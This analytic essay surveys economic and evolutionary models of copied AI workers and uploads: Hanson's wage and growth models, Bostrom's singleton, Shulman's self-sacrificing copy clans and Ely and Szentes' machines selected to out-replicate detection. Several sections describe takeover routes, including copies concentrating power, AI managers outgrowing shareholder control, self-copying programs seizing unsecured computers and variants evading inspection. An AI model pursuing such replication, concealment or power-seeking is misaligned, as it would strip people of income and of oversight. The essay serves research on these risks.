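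The result for humans changes if they keep some jobs to themselves. Hanson suggests that customers might pay for the status of being served by a real person. If such jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise with it. In a second version of the model, machines take over jobs one type at a time, starting with those in which humans have the smallest advantage. With plausible numbers, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years.

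The growth rates are much less certain than the direction of wages. When Hanson lets technology improve with experience, so that faster production brings faster progress, lowering the labour exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth keeps accelerating and never reaches a steady rate. The basic model also assumes that factories produce machines instantly, the machines never wear out and their price keeps falling however many investors buy. A shortage of chips or power would slow growth and give more of the income to the owners of the scarce resource.

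Hanson defended the high growth rates by citing his own projection of historical trends, whose median prediction was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. World output instead grew by about 3% in 2025, a rate at which it would take more than twenty years to double. He had warned that the projection was very uncertain, and its failure is only weak evidence about what would happen once machines could do most jobs. But it removes one of his reasons for finding growth of 45% believable.

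### Tasks that hold the economy back

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that growth could be slower because it may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential but hard to improve. If half the time needed to build a house goes on work that AI can't speed up, making the other half instantaneous only doubles the rate of building. In Hanson's formula, by contrast, enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another.

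Bottlenecks could also protect wages. If only people can do the slow, essential tasks, those tasks become more valuable as everything around them gets cheaper. But this protection ends when AI systems learn to do them. The remaining bottlenecks would then be things like electricity, minerals and land, and their owners would receive the income.

Pascual Restrepo, another economist, considers that later stage in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work and that the supply of compute keeps growing. In his model, a person's wage approaches the value of the compute needed to do the same work, and labour's share of total income approaches zero. A surgeon can still earn a good living if replacing them takes a lot of valuable compute. This result is less bleak than the bookkeeping example, where copies of the worker are cheap to run,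 but in both, people's share of the economy depends on what they own.

According to the theory, people who own nothing would be poor if nobody taxed the new income or gave them a share of it. The theory does not predict whether governments would do so. It suggests that they could afford to if they still had the power to tax the owners of the machines, because total output would be far larger.

### The Age of Em

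In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson returned to uploads, which he calls ems (short for emulations), and tried to describe their society in detail. In his scenario, most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. They typically think about a thousand times faster than a human, work most of the time and earn wages close to subsistence. Ordinary humans live on their investments at the edge of the em economy.

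That economy doubles about once a month, which would multiply its size roughly 4,000-fold in a year. The 2001 model gave much slower growth. The faster rate comes mainly from a historical comparison, which IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* also presents. Farming made the world economy grow hundreds of times faster than foraging had, and industry then made it grow dozens of times faster than farming. A third jump of similar size would cut today's doubling time of about fifteen years to between a few weeks and a few months, but two earlier jumps are very little evidence for the size of a third.

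Hanson puts the odds that the book's whole forecast is accurate at less than one in a thousand, as the interviewer Andy Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. He means the book more as a demonstration of how to study the future carefully. A critical reviewer on Econlib (2016) accepted brain emulation for the sake of argument, but complained that Hanson did not reason rigorously from it.

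The order of inventions has also differed from what Hanson expected. In a talk about the book, he said that AI researchers with at least twenty years of experience usually told him their field had come 5 to 10% of the way to human abilities in that time. At that pace, ordinary software would need another two to four centuries. Language models have since made that estimate look far too slow, while nobody has emulated a human brain. The book's predictions about personality and social life depend on workers who began as people, but its wage prediction requires only that workers be cheap to copy, so it applies more easily to AI systems.

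An em might own its wages, or at least what remains after it has paid its debts, but today's AI systems own nothing. Any gap between a copy's earnings and its running cost therefore belongs to the company or person running it. Competition would still close that gap, but humans would accumulate the profits until then.

### How human economies left the limit

Before about 1800, most people lived in economies that behaved roughly as Malthus described. In England, for example, the Black Death killed up to half the population in the fourteenth century, and the survivors had more land each. Labourers' wages rose so much that the government tried to cap them by law. Landowners, who had done well while workers were plentiful, became worse off.

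According to a 2007 Econlib post about the economic historian Gregory Clark, halving a population may double the survivors' standard of living. By Clark's account, England took about two centuries to return to its earlier population, an average growth rate of about 0.35% a year. A similar loss of AI workers would keep wages up only until owners obtained the hardware to replace them.

Over the past two centuries, the average person became more than ten times richer, even though the world's population rose about eightfold. As people became richer, they chose to have fewer children. The post argues that large populations helped make people richer, because more people produce more ideas. By that reasoning, the plague may have delayed the Industrial Revolution by two centuries.

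A large population of AI workers might also speed up invention, but invention alone wouldn't raise their wages. Humans became richer because their population could not grow as fast as output. If owners can add copies as fast as output grows, faster growth leads to more copies rather than higher wages.

The other way out was smaller families, but Hanson doubts this would last even among humans. He thinks today's low birth rates are a temporary result of rapid change, and points to the Hutterites, a religious group in North America that averaged nine children per family for a century. If every child survived and stayed, such a group would grow 4.5-fold each generation. Starting from one person in 100,000, it could make up half of an otherwise stable population in about eight generations.

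That hasn't happened, partly because children often don't share their parents' values. Hutterite families have also become much smaller since the mid-twentieth century. Copies resemble their original far more closely than children resemble their parents, so a restraint that human culture has maintained for a few generations would be much harder to maintain among copies free to multiply. It would be easy if people owned all the hardware and agreed on a limit, but such an agreement has no close parallel in human population history.

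### What competition might remove

Competition might also eliminate activities that people value, which could be worse than low wages. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if such activities no longer helped anyone compete. Humans spend much of their time on humour, music, games and love, which may have evolved because they helped our ancestors attract partners and allies. Digital minds could find more efficient ways to show their worth. Minds that devoted all their resources to work and copying would then grow faster than those that still took time to enjoy themselves.

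In Bostrom's more extreme scenario, a digital mind could hand over parts of its thinking to specialised programs that did the job better. If this continued, the economy might eventually consist of very efficient programs with no experiences at all. Output would be enormous, but nobody would be able to enjoy it. Bostrom's remedy is a singleton that could control the competition.

Whether this could happen depends on whether complex thought requires consciousness. If it does, selection would preserve consciousness. If consciousness is instead a side effect of how brains happen to be built, it could be lost once a more efficient design was available. Nobody knows which is true, so it is hard to rule the scenario out or assign it a probability.

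The blogger Scott Alexander generalised the argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), where "Moloch", the name of an ancient god, stands for competition that everyone involved would like to stop. In one of his examples, rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and have time to make art. Their numbers grow until food is short. Some rats then give up art to spend more time looking for food, and they are slightly more likely to survive. After enough generations no rats make art, and any that tried to revive it would die out. Each rat would prefer an island with fewer rats and more art, but none can bring that about alone.

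Alexander lists four things that have kept human societies from going the same way:

- Resources have sometimes been plentiful enough that people could afford to be inefficient.
- Workers have physical limits, so an employer who starves them gets less work.
- Firms have to please customers and attract employees, which ties profit to what people want.
- Governments and social norms can stop people from competing in harmful ways.

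He argues that technology could weaken the first three. Fast copying uses up spare resources, machines don't need rest, and firms that employ machines and sell to machines have no reason to please people. Technology could make the remaining one, coordination, either easier or harder.

AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024) gives a more ordinary example. Shoppers today don't compare every price, so a firm can treat its staff a little better than it must and still survive. If AI tools always found the cheapest seller, firms could no longer do this, and many workers would be worse off while customers saved very little. But AI Impacts also notes that no known case of this kind of competition has been bad enough to threaten humanity, and that AI could reduce some harmful races, for example by giving rivals better information about who is ahead.

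A blog reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because his examples seem to assume completely selfish agents. It contends that cooperation could win if agents were only 95% selfish. This describes people reasonably well, since they do make some sacrifices to punish cheats and keep promises. It works less well for a population under strong selection, where competition could remove the remaining 5% unless it helped agents compete or somebody protected it.

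### Whether a life at subsistence is worth living

Hanson disputes the assumption that a poor population of copies is a bad outcome. He argues that an upload that copies itself when wages are low shows that it prefers many poorer copies to one richer one, and compares this to parents who have children despite the cost. Most humans in history lived near subsistence, and few seem to have thought their lives were not worth living. On this view, a trillion hard-working minds that are glad to exist could be better than a few billion comfortable ones.

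Bostrom discusses whether copied workers would enjoy their lives in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that a blog reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017). He warns readers not to judge by how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families again, because the copies might come from people who love their work. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to the book, lists other considerations, including whether happiness makes workers more productive and whether digital minds would escape common causes of misery such as injury. It also notes that owners might often find it convenient to make a copy for one task and then switch it off.

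These arguments show that low pay need not mean suffering. But a copy's willingness to work is weak evidence that its life is good, because investors would select willing workers whether they enjoyed the job or had merely lost the ability to object. It is also unclear whether AI systems have any experiences at all. Even if the copies had good lives, that would not help the people who lost wages to them.

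### Copying the winning strategy

Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano have each questioned whether competition must eliminate what people value. If growing as fast as possible is the best strategy, agents with almost any long-term goal can adopt it. An agent that wants music and happy lives can work as hard and invest as much as one that only wants to spread, then spend its wealth on those things later.

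Shulman imagines two civilisations racing to settle space. One wants only to expand, while the other wants to fill the universe with happy lives. The second can send out equally fast probes with a small extra instruction to start building a good society once there is nothing left to reach. Even if this slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would fall behind by only a hundredth of a light year over ten billion light years, which is far too little to affect who gets which galaxies. The instruction also needn't change along the way as genes do, because digital records can be checked against backup copies.

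The same reasoning applies to two lineages that each hold half of the available compute. If one grows by 12% per period and the other spends enough on leisure to grow by only 10%, the second lineage's share falls to about 14% after 100 periods. If it postpones the leisure and also grows by 12%, it keeps its half. This contradicts an important step in Bostrom's scenario, because selection removes agents that spend resources on what they value during the competition, but not agents that value the same things and wait to spend on them.

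Postponing consumption only works if a lineage can eventually stop competing safely. In Shulman's example, the race ends because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies out of reach. Competition on Earth has no such natural end, and a lineage that began to enjoy its wealth would again lose ground to one that kept investing. To enjoy its wealth safely, it would need property rights that its rivals respected, or a defence that used only part of that wealth. Its values would also have to survive many rounds of copying and redesign, including redesigns that made its members better at competing.

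Under this argument, people would keep their existing shares, so those who start with very little would also end with very little. To keep their shares, people would also need AI systems that pursued human goals as effectively as rival systems pursued their own. If making a system trustworthy slowed it down, the delay would have the same effect as the spending on leisure in the example.

People also have needs they can't postpone. They have to eat, breathe and stay warm throughout the competition, whereas a lineage of programs can put off everything except its running costs until the competition is over. If growth at full speed uses up the land and energy that keep people alive, they can't benefit from the wealth it leaves afterwards.

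## Whether competition ends in one controlling entity or many

A lineage that postpones everything it values until the competition is over will get none of it unless the competition ends. It would end if one power got so far ahead that nobody could challenge it. AI could make such a lead easier to build than it has been for any company or country so far, but it could also help rivals catch up or break away.

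### How a lead grows

Suppose two countries have economies of the same size. One doubles every 16 years and the other every 20. The first takes 208 years to become six times as large as the second, which leaves plenty of time for the second to copy whatever the first is doing better. Now suppose copied workers cut the doubling times to four weeks and five weeks. The first economy is then six times as large after one year and 37 times as large after two.

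Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, treats it as a serious possibility that the economy could double every few weeks once uploads can do most jobs. He argues that a country with a clear growth advantage could soon hold most of the world's economic and military power, and that a large enough lead might let it disarm other countries.

A head start also matters more when growth is fast, even if everyone grows at the same rate. If resources double every *T* months, a competitor *L* months ahead of a rival on the same path has 2^(L/T) times the rival's resources. A three-month lead gives the leader 12% more resources if they double every 18 months, as in Hanson's growth model, and eight times as many if they double every month, as in *The Age of Em*. The leader might then make the lead permanent. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) suggests that an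 agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies on which its own security depends.

These calculations assume that rivals don't learn the leader's methods. They also assume that chip factories and power stations can multiply as fast as software, but both currently take years to build.

### Large owners of compute

A developer pays for training once, however many copies it then runs. If training costs a billion dollars, a company running a million copies has to recover $1,000 from each, while one running a hundred million has to recover only $10. The larger company can charge less or spend more on training the next model.

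In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) applies similar reasoning to management. He imagines a central AI that runs Google, learns from everything its copies see, and spends $100 billion worth of compute a year on planning. Few other companies could justify that, because a decision that raises profits by 1% is worth a hundred times as much to a company with a hundred times the profits, and may take no more compute to reach.

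A few companies already make much of the investment in compute. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the four companies' combined capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025, so the $725 billion forecast for 2026 would be a 77% rise. Not all of this buys computers, since Amazon also builds warehouses. The four also compete with each other and rent out much of their hardware, and even a little competition matters, as the bookkeeping example showed. The figures are therefore much stronger evidence that a small group could dominate compute than that one company will.

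### Copies willing to accept deletion

An organisation could own most of the compute and still not act as a single entity. Employees have their own careers and sometimes leave for rivals, and managers spend much of their time working out whom to trust. A copy clan, a group of copies of one original that share its aims and act together, could avoid many of these problems. In the extreme case, which Shulman calls a superorganism, the clan's members will sacrifice themselves for its aims. His paper is about uploads, but in a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he made the same argument about any software that could replace human workers.

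Shulman begins with the advantages of being able to delete copies. People work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired. A clan could save an upload's state at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer task, the clan could save a new state once the upload had learned what the task required, and start copies from there.

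Deletion would also allow very large training experiments. A clan could teach a million copies in different ways, test them, and use the best as the template for the next generation. It could also change the emulation software to imitate drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expects most of these changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so the clan would have to delete the failures and reuse their hardware.

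Loyalty would also be easier to secure. The clan could put one saved version through exhaustive tests and staged temptations, then use only short-lived copies of it, so that no copy's aims had time to change.

An upload that wanted to go on living would try to avoid deletion. The gains therefore go to clans whose members accept it, and Shulman thinks that some people already hold views that would let them do so. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive if a machine destroys your body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that you die. Someone who holds the first view might not mind being deleted at the end of a day's work. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even an upload that cares only about its own descendants has a reason to spread this acceptance. If it makes two copies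 and cares about both equally, it will want them to care about each other.

The market for compute then favours the more productive uploads. Suppose an ordinary upload produces a dollar's worth of work an hour, on hardware that rents for a dollar an hour. A clan whose members each produce $1.20 an hour on the same hardware can pay more than a dollar in rent, but ordinary uploads that depend on wages cannot. The clan therefore outbids them for the hardware, and would do so even with a much smaller advantage.

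A clan could also profit from its improvements without help from the courts. A company that sells a better upload has to stop its customers from copying it, since unlimited copying would push wages down to the cost of running a copy. Members of a clan can decline to make the extra copies. In the bookkeeping example, they would stop at 25 copies and keep the $25 an hour.

A government could forbid all this, but Shulman expects countries that allowed it to outgrow those that didn't. He also thinks superorganisms would be more willing to fight. Suppose each of two powers can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. People who each want to live would find that appalling, but a superorganism could treat it like any other round of deletions, as long as it could use the spoils to quickly build hardware for replacements. Retaliation might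 also destroy the chip factories, however, which would prevent a quick recovery.

Today's AI models fit some of this argument better than uploads would. A chatbot starts each conversation from the same weights, and its instances stop running when the work is done, so nobody has to find a model that consents. But these copies don't form a clan, because they mostly pursue the aims of whoever is using them. Two instances of one model can work for opposite sides of the same lawsuit. Copies with identical weights could share aims, but only if somebody gave them those aims or training produced them by accident.

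### Hanson's objections

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson observes that successful species and organisations share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones. The parts of a brain are better integrated than a family, and a firm is better integrated than a nation. He suspects this is because maintaining shared values takes a lot of effort. Hanson reads Shulman as treating values like a small file that a clan can copy into every member. But a mind's values may not be separable from the rest of it, so copies that adapt to different work may come to want different things, and finding and correcting the differences could be difficult.

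Replacing copies every day would prevent this drift but discard what they had learned. A clan that always restarted from one saved version would need one that performed well on average across all jobs, and it would lose particular jobs to specialists. Merging the specialists back into one mind may be difficult.

Hanson also thinks that contracts and property rights would bring most of the same gains more cheaply. An upload could agree before its creation to stop running when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little, and that system didn't require them to be devoted to one another. A society of uploads would need property rights anyway, to stop one clan from robbing or enslaving another.

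He concedes that workers trained from one original would coordinate a little better than strangers, but he thinks this implies organisations somewhat larger than today's, not one that covers the world. This fairly limits the conclusions we can draw from the economic part of Shulman's argument. It doesn't deal with the war example, because no court enforces contracts between two powers that can destroy each other.

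### Firms that could be copied

Companies vary, compete and go bankrupt, but Gwern Branwen argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that they can't replicate. Branwen uses this to explain why today's businesses are not all super-efficient descendants of a single company from fifty years ago. A bacterium divides into two cells that are very hard to tell apart, whereas a company's new division may have none of the qualities that made the parent successful, because those depended on particular people.

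Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, explains the problem with an equation by the geneticist George Price:

change in the average of a trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

The covariance is large when members with more of the trait also leave more offspring. But the equation holds in this simple form only if offspring inherit the trait fully. If each new company keeps 30% of what set its parent apart, less than 1% of the difference survives after four generations, so selection cannot build on its earlier results. About 96% would survive if each kept 99%.

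Patel argues that firms staffed entirely by AI could be copied, whereas Branwen says human firms cannot. Investors can't send a hundred Elon Musks into a hundred industries with $100 million each, but they could do this with an AI that was equally good at building companies. They could also copy whole teams that had worked well together. Copies of the chief executive could replace every middle manager, answer every customer and review every piece of code, so that the whole company followed a single plan. Factories, licences and customers' trust would still take time to acquire, but the skills and habits that human companies fail to pass on could be copied as files.

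Patel then asks whether the first such firm would take over the whole economy. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because directing people is often cheaper than negotiating with them over every task. Companies should therefore grow when internal coordination gets cheaper, and for copies of one mind it could be very cheap. Patel expects much larger firms, but he doesn't think a single giant is inevitable. He borrows another idea from Branwen, that planning inside a company is fast but can be badly wrong, while profit and bankruptcy are slow tests whose results the company can't dispute. If a firm grew too large, those tests might no longer constrain it, and it could go on carrying out a bad plan efficiently.

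This is a reason to expect that one enormous firm would perform badly, but not that it would fall. The Soviet Union planned its economy for about six decades without such a test. A firm that could keep new competitors out might likewise survive its mistakes. Patel says he is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

Copyable firms also might not evolve for long. Yudkowsky points out that limited resources alone don't keep selection going, because old members have to die or shrink to make room for new ones. If copies of one firm filled the economy and stayed there, selection would stop. He adds that designers could make copying instructions so sensitive to errors that no altered copy would work. A commenter on his post replied that a single change can be enough for disaster, without any further evolution, as when one self-copying machine loses the circuit that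 makes it stop.

### What could split a clan

Copies with the same values can still come into conflict if those values are selfish. If each copy wants its own survival, or money for itself, two identical copies may fight over the only available computer. A clan needs members that care about the same outcome, regardless of which member brings it about. Later experiments with AI agents have looked at whether they form factions.

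Living bodies show that very large groups of copies can stay united. Almost all the cells in a human body descend from one fertilised egg, and Branwen notes that only a handful of the trillions begin to form a cancer over a lifetime. But most body cells cannot leave descendants outside the body, so breaking away gains them nothing in the long run. An AI copy that took the clan's weights and found its own hardware could start a rival lineage. The clan would have to guard against that for as long as outside hardware was available.

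Distance makes it harder for a clan to stay coordinated. A signal reaches the far side of the Earth in about a tenth of a second, which would feel like less than two minutes to a mind running a thousand times faster than ours. A signal to Mars takes between 3 and 22 minutes, which would feel like two to fifteen days to the same mind. A clan spread over several planets could not consult its leadership about anything urgent, and its branches would have more time to diverge.

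### How smaller powers could survive

Even a united clan may be unable to defeat its rivals. Suppose that an attacker needs *k* times the resources of the defender to win. A power with a share *s* of all resources can then hold out against everyone else together if

s > 1 / (1 + k)

If attackers need three times the defender's resources to win, a defender with a quarter of the world's resources is safe. If they need 99 times as much, 1% is enough. But if attackers can win with a third of the defender's resources, nobody with less than three quarters of the world's resources is safe, and whoever gains a small lead has a strong reason to strike first. Nobody knows what *k* would be for conflicts between advanced AI systems, and it could differ between computer networks and physical weapons. Bostrom expects surveillance and reliable lie detection to favour central control, and cryptography to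 work against some forms of it.

Governments can also stop a company from dominating. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, which became 34 companies. Breaking up a copy clan might work less well. A court could divide the hardware among new owners, but if every part kept the same AI managers with the same aims, the managers could raise prices together without communicating. Competition law depends heavily on finding agreements between rivals, and in this case there might not be any. Governments could also become dominant themselves, since a state that used copies as its police and soldiers would need fewer people to cooperate with it.

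When AI models spread quickly, more competitors can keep up. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Developers hold back some of their strongest models, so these figures understate the lead of the best laboratories. By the earlier formula, a three-month lead matters little at today's rates of economic growth but would matter a lot if resources doubled every month.

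However, a group that downloads an open model still needs hardware to run it. A group with an equally good model and 1% of the leader's hardware can run about 1% as many copies. Open models therefore equalise the quality of AI workers more than their number. If Patel is right that the largest firms will gain most from extra compute, many organisations could have excellent models while one or two of them did most of the work.

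### The race at a frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson models colonists who compete to spread between the stars when nobody can coordinate them. Each colony lands at an "oasis", such as a star, grows for a while, and sends out "seeds" to found new colonies. Many seeds die on the way. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so each belongs to whoever arrives first.

Let *x* be the distance between one colony and the next, *T* the time from one landing to the next, and *G* the average number of a colony's seeds that survive. The colonists at the leading edge are those who reach the highest value of

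x / T, subject to G ≥ 1

In the simplest case *G* is exactly one at the edge. If two seeds survived on average, a colony could leave earlier with fewer seeds and still replace itself, and its descendants would become the new leading edge. Selection therefore favours colonists that use every surplus to advance faster, so losses in flight cancel out even large growth at each oasis.

The colonists would also invest heavily in seeds that can withstand the journey. In one of Hanson's illustrations, a trillion plain seeds are worth a million seeds that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are twice as penetrating again. This is because halving the danger per unit of distance changes a seed's chance of survival to its square root, for example from one in a trillion to one in a million.

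Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the thick trunks. The colonists use whatever supports fast growth and move on. Few stay behind to build anything lasting, and those who do hurry to catch up. Many powers compete in this scenario, but they don't form a dense population at the Malthusian limit, because most of the territory behind the frontier is nearly empty.

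The conclusion depends on there being no property rights, on colonists having varied or changeable aims, and on the process lasting long enough for selection to work. Hanson lists coordination among colonies as something he neglected, and in a later essay (Hanson 2008) he writes that our descendants' behaviour at the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raises the further doubt that if colonists travel very far in each step, there are few generations between the start and the end, and selection has much less time to change them.

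Most resources on Earth already have owners, so the model fits AI companies poorly as long as courts and police can protect property. It fits better where nobody enforces ownership. For example, the first self-copying program to reach a poorly secured computer would take it, so a program that paused to do anything else would lose computers to faster ones.

### One owner and a billion copies

Mass copying could still leave all the important decisions to one controlling entity. In Patel's automated Google, millions of AI workers carry out one plan. Shulman imagines a state with billions of copies of the same few saved minds, perhaps with one official to watch every other resident.

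The owner would also decide whether the population reached the Malthusian limit, just as the single bookkeeping company could choose to stop at 25 copies.

It is less clear that the legal owner would be in control. Patel expects the knowledge gap between managers and shareholders to widen, because AI managers would know everything about the company while shareholders would know roughly what they know now. If all the managers were copies with the same aims, shareholders could not rely on a dissenting manager to tell them about a problem. A person or government that owned every copy could therefore lose power to the copies even if none escaped onto other hardware.

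### Permanent rule and unstoppable competition

Bostrom uses "singleton" very broadly. The term covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise went unnoticed. Even a moral code could count if people everywhere followed it and penalised anyone who broke it. All of these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, including arms races and the race into space.

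A singleton could also change what selection favours. If, as before, one variant grows by 12% per period and the rest by 10%, a singleton could cancel the difference by removing about 1.8% of the faster variant's copies each period, without stopping copying or redesigning any of the systems. *What is a Singleton?* says only that a singleton could reshape fitness in this way. Bostrom's 2004 paper on human evolution goes further and argues that, under certain conditions, only global control would work.

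The stronger claim is partly true by definition, because any rule that everyone obeyed would make the world a singleton in Bostrom's sense. But partial agreements do have a real weakness, because if the owners of the faster variant refused to join, their variant would still take over eventually, however many others complied.

Bostrom thinks Earth will more likely than not end up with a singleton. He points to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international organisations. The recent record is more mixed. The United Nations began with 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, mostly because empires broke up.

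A singleton might have bad aims, and in Bostrom's words, "All the eggs are in one basket." When a country fails today, its people can leave, its neighbours can intervene, and better-run societies can serve as examples. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to do any of this. Past dictatorships have also ended because the dictator died or the soldiers refused to fire. Shulman's copied officials would prevent both, since the state replaces each of them with a fresh copy before its loyalty can weaken. The same method could also protect a liberal constitution, so the outcome would depend on the rulers' initial aims.

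Competition can become unstoppable without anyone having bad aims. Shulman describes developers who can raise productivity with a change that might also drive their uploads insane or alter their values. Each has to accept the risk, because those who refuse may fall below subsistence. If this continued long enough, it could eliminate most of what people value, as in Bostrom's account of minds without play or consciousness. An agreement or a victory could still end the competition, so it is less final than permanent rule, though that would not help people who died before it ended.

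A singleton might form by agreement, without anyone conquering the world. Shulman suggests that rival powers, each run by its own copy clan, could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams. Each clan would supply some of the inspectors, who would watch each other as well as the population. Inspectors could send only short, public messages, to prevent them from passing secrets in code, and their clans would regularly return them to an earlier saved state so that they could not take home what they had learned. With enough such teams, several clans would together form a singleton. The scheme requires checking that a copy is loyal and that its hardware is secure, and no one can yet reliably check the loyalty of large AI models.

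Shulman expects uploads to want a singleton as a way out of the competition, but selection would already be changing them while they tried to build one. A singleton that formed late could make permanent the values of whichever population had won by then. He therefore suggests choosing and testing the first uploads carefully, while people still have most of the influence over what they are like.

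## Mathematical models of AI spreading through markets and alongside humans

Selection can change a population of AI systems long before any single power gains control of it. It favours the systems that grow fastest, and a system's growth depends on whether people buy it, supply it with electricity and repair it when it fails. Two economic models describe where these decisions could lead. In one, ordinary competition fills the economy with machines that produce nothing for people. In the other, AI systems can spread by helping people, but only under fairly demanding conditions.

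### An economy of machines that build machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) describe an economy with three goods: machines, electricity and consumer goods. A machine lasts for one period and can produce new machines, consumer goods or both. The supply of electricity is fixed. People own the firms and the electricity, and they want as many consumer goods as possible.

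Each machine first builds *h* new machines, where *h* is the only setting in its software, and the rest of its output goes to consumers. It installs its own software on every machine it builds, so its descendants have the same *h*. People cannot change the software, but they choose how much electricity each machine gets and can unplug it.

If *H* machines with *E* units of electricity produce F(H, E) units of output, then *H* of those units have to replace the worn-out machines. People get the rest:

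consumption = F(H, E) − H

Suppose there are 100 units of electricity and F(H, E) = 4HE / (H + E).

| Machines | Output per machine | Total output | Replacement machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.67 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 150 | 1.60 | 240 | 150 | 90 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines, each of which builds one replacement and one unit of consumer goods. Adding machines raises total output, but each machine then gets less electricity, and replacing the extra machines uses up more than the extra output. At 300 machines, the Malthusian limit for machines, each one can only replace itself, and people get nothing.

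### Prices when buyers can see the software

In this example, a machine, a unit of electricity and a unit of consumer goods each cost $1 when there are 100 machines. A firm spends $2 on a machine and its electricity, sells one new machine and one unit of goods for a total of $2, and breaks even.

Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with *h* set to 1.2. Using the same electricity as a standard machine, each builds 1.2 machines and 0.8 units of consumer goods. If buyers pay a dollar for any machine, the firm still earns $2, so it has no reason to object. The variant grows by 20% per period, while standard machines only replace themselves.

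Buyers who can see the software can stop this by paying nothing for the variant. Its owner then earns only 80 cents from the consumer goods, less than the dollar the electricity costs, so the owner leaves it unplugged and it stops multiplying. This only requires buyers to avoid machines that would lose them money, even if nobody cares about the economy as a whole.

When buyers can see a machine's software, containment is possible but not guaranteed. Ely and Szentes also find an equilibrium in this case where every machine costs a dollar regardless of its software. People get just as many consumer goods at first, but the variant can spread.

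### When buyers can almost see it

If buyers cannot tell machines apart at all, every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity. Any variant with *h* above one then spreads. Its advantage disappears only when each machine has so little electricity that it can build just one other machine, whatever its setting. In the example, that happens at 300 machines.

The main result is about buyers who can see almost everything. Before buying a machine, they observe a signal *S* of how many machines its parent built:

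S = h + X

Here *X* is a random error between −*a* and *a*. A standard machine builds one copy, so its signal never exceeds 1 + *a*, and anything higher reveals a variant. Suppose people destroy all the offspring of any machine with such a signal, which is harsher than any price cut. A rare variant with *h* above one still grows each period by a factor of at least

h · G(1 + a − h)

where G(z) is the probability that the error is no larger than *z*.

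For example, suppose the error is at most 0.1 in either direction, and its probability density falls linearly from a peak at zero to zero at both ends. A variant that builds 5% too many machines exceeds the limit 12.5% of the time, so its growth factor is 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, and it dies out. A variant that builds only 1% too many exceeds the limit 0.5% of the time, so its growth factor is 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, and it spreads.

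Halving the number of extra copies halves the variant's advantage but cuts its risk of detection to a quarter. So however accurate the signal is, a small enough deviation still benefits the variant. Ely and Szentes prove that variants can always invade the efficient economy unless buyers see the software perfectly. In the only evolutionarily stable equilibrium, meaning one that a small number of variants cannot take over, machines build only machines and humans consume nothing.

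The signal's accuracy still greatly affects how fast this happens. In the example, the most successful variant gains about 0.5% per period and needs about 930 periods to become a hundred times as common. If the signal were ten times as accurate, it would gain only 0.005% per period and need about 92,000 periods. The proof also has a limited scope, because it establishes only which equilibria variants can invade. It doesn't cover how an economy would get from the efficient equilibrium to zero consumption, or how people would respond as their consumption fell.

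### What the market result assumes

The argument works only if the chance of detection falls faster than the variant's advantage. Ely and Szentes ensure this by assuming that the probability density of the measurement error is continuous, so that it falls to zero at the edges of its range. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a variant with 1% extra copies would exceed the limit 5% of the time, so it would shrink. The claim that any loss of transparency is fatal therefore depends partly on this technical assumption.

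Another reason for the result is that buyers never reject a machine whose signal is within the normal range, because each buyer knows it is almost certainly standard. A regulator could be stricter. In the example, scrapping every machine with a signal above 1.08, instead of 1.10, would destroy 2% of the standard machines but 4.5% of those with 1% extra copies. The variant would then shrink relative to the standard machines by about 1.6% per period, and even smaller deviations would no longer give an advantage. The standard machines would have to build about 2% more copies to replace their losses, which is far better for people than having no consumer goods.

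People could also compare each machine's software with a trusted original. A computer can check whether two files are identical, so nobody would need to understand how the software works. This check would catch the copying errors that create variants in the model. It would help less with variants that developers release on purpose, because a new version has no trusted original to compare it with.

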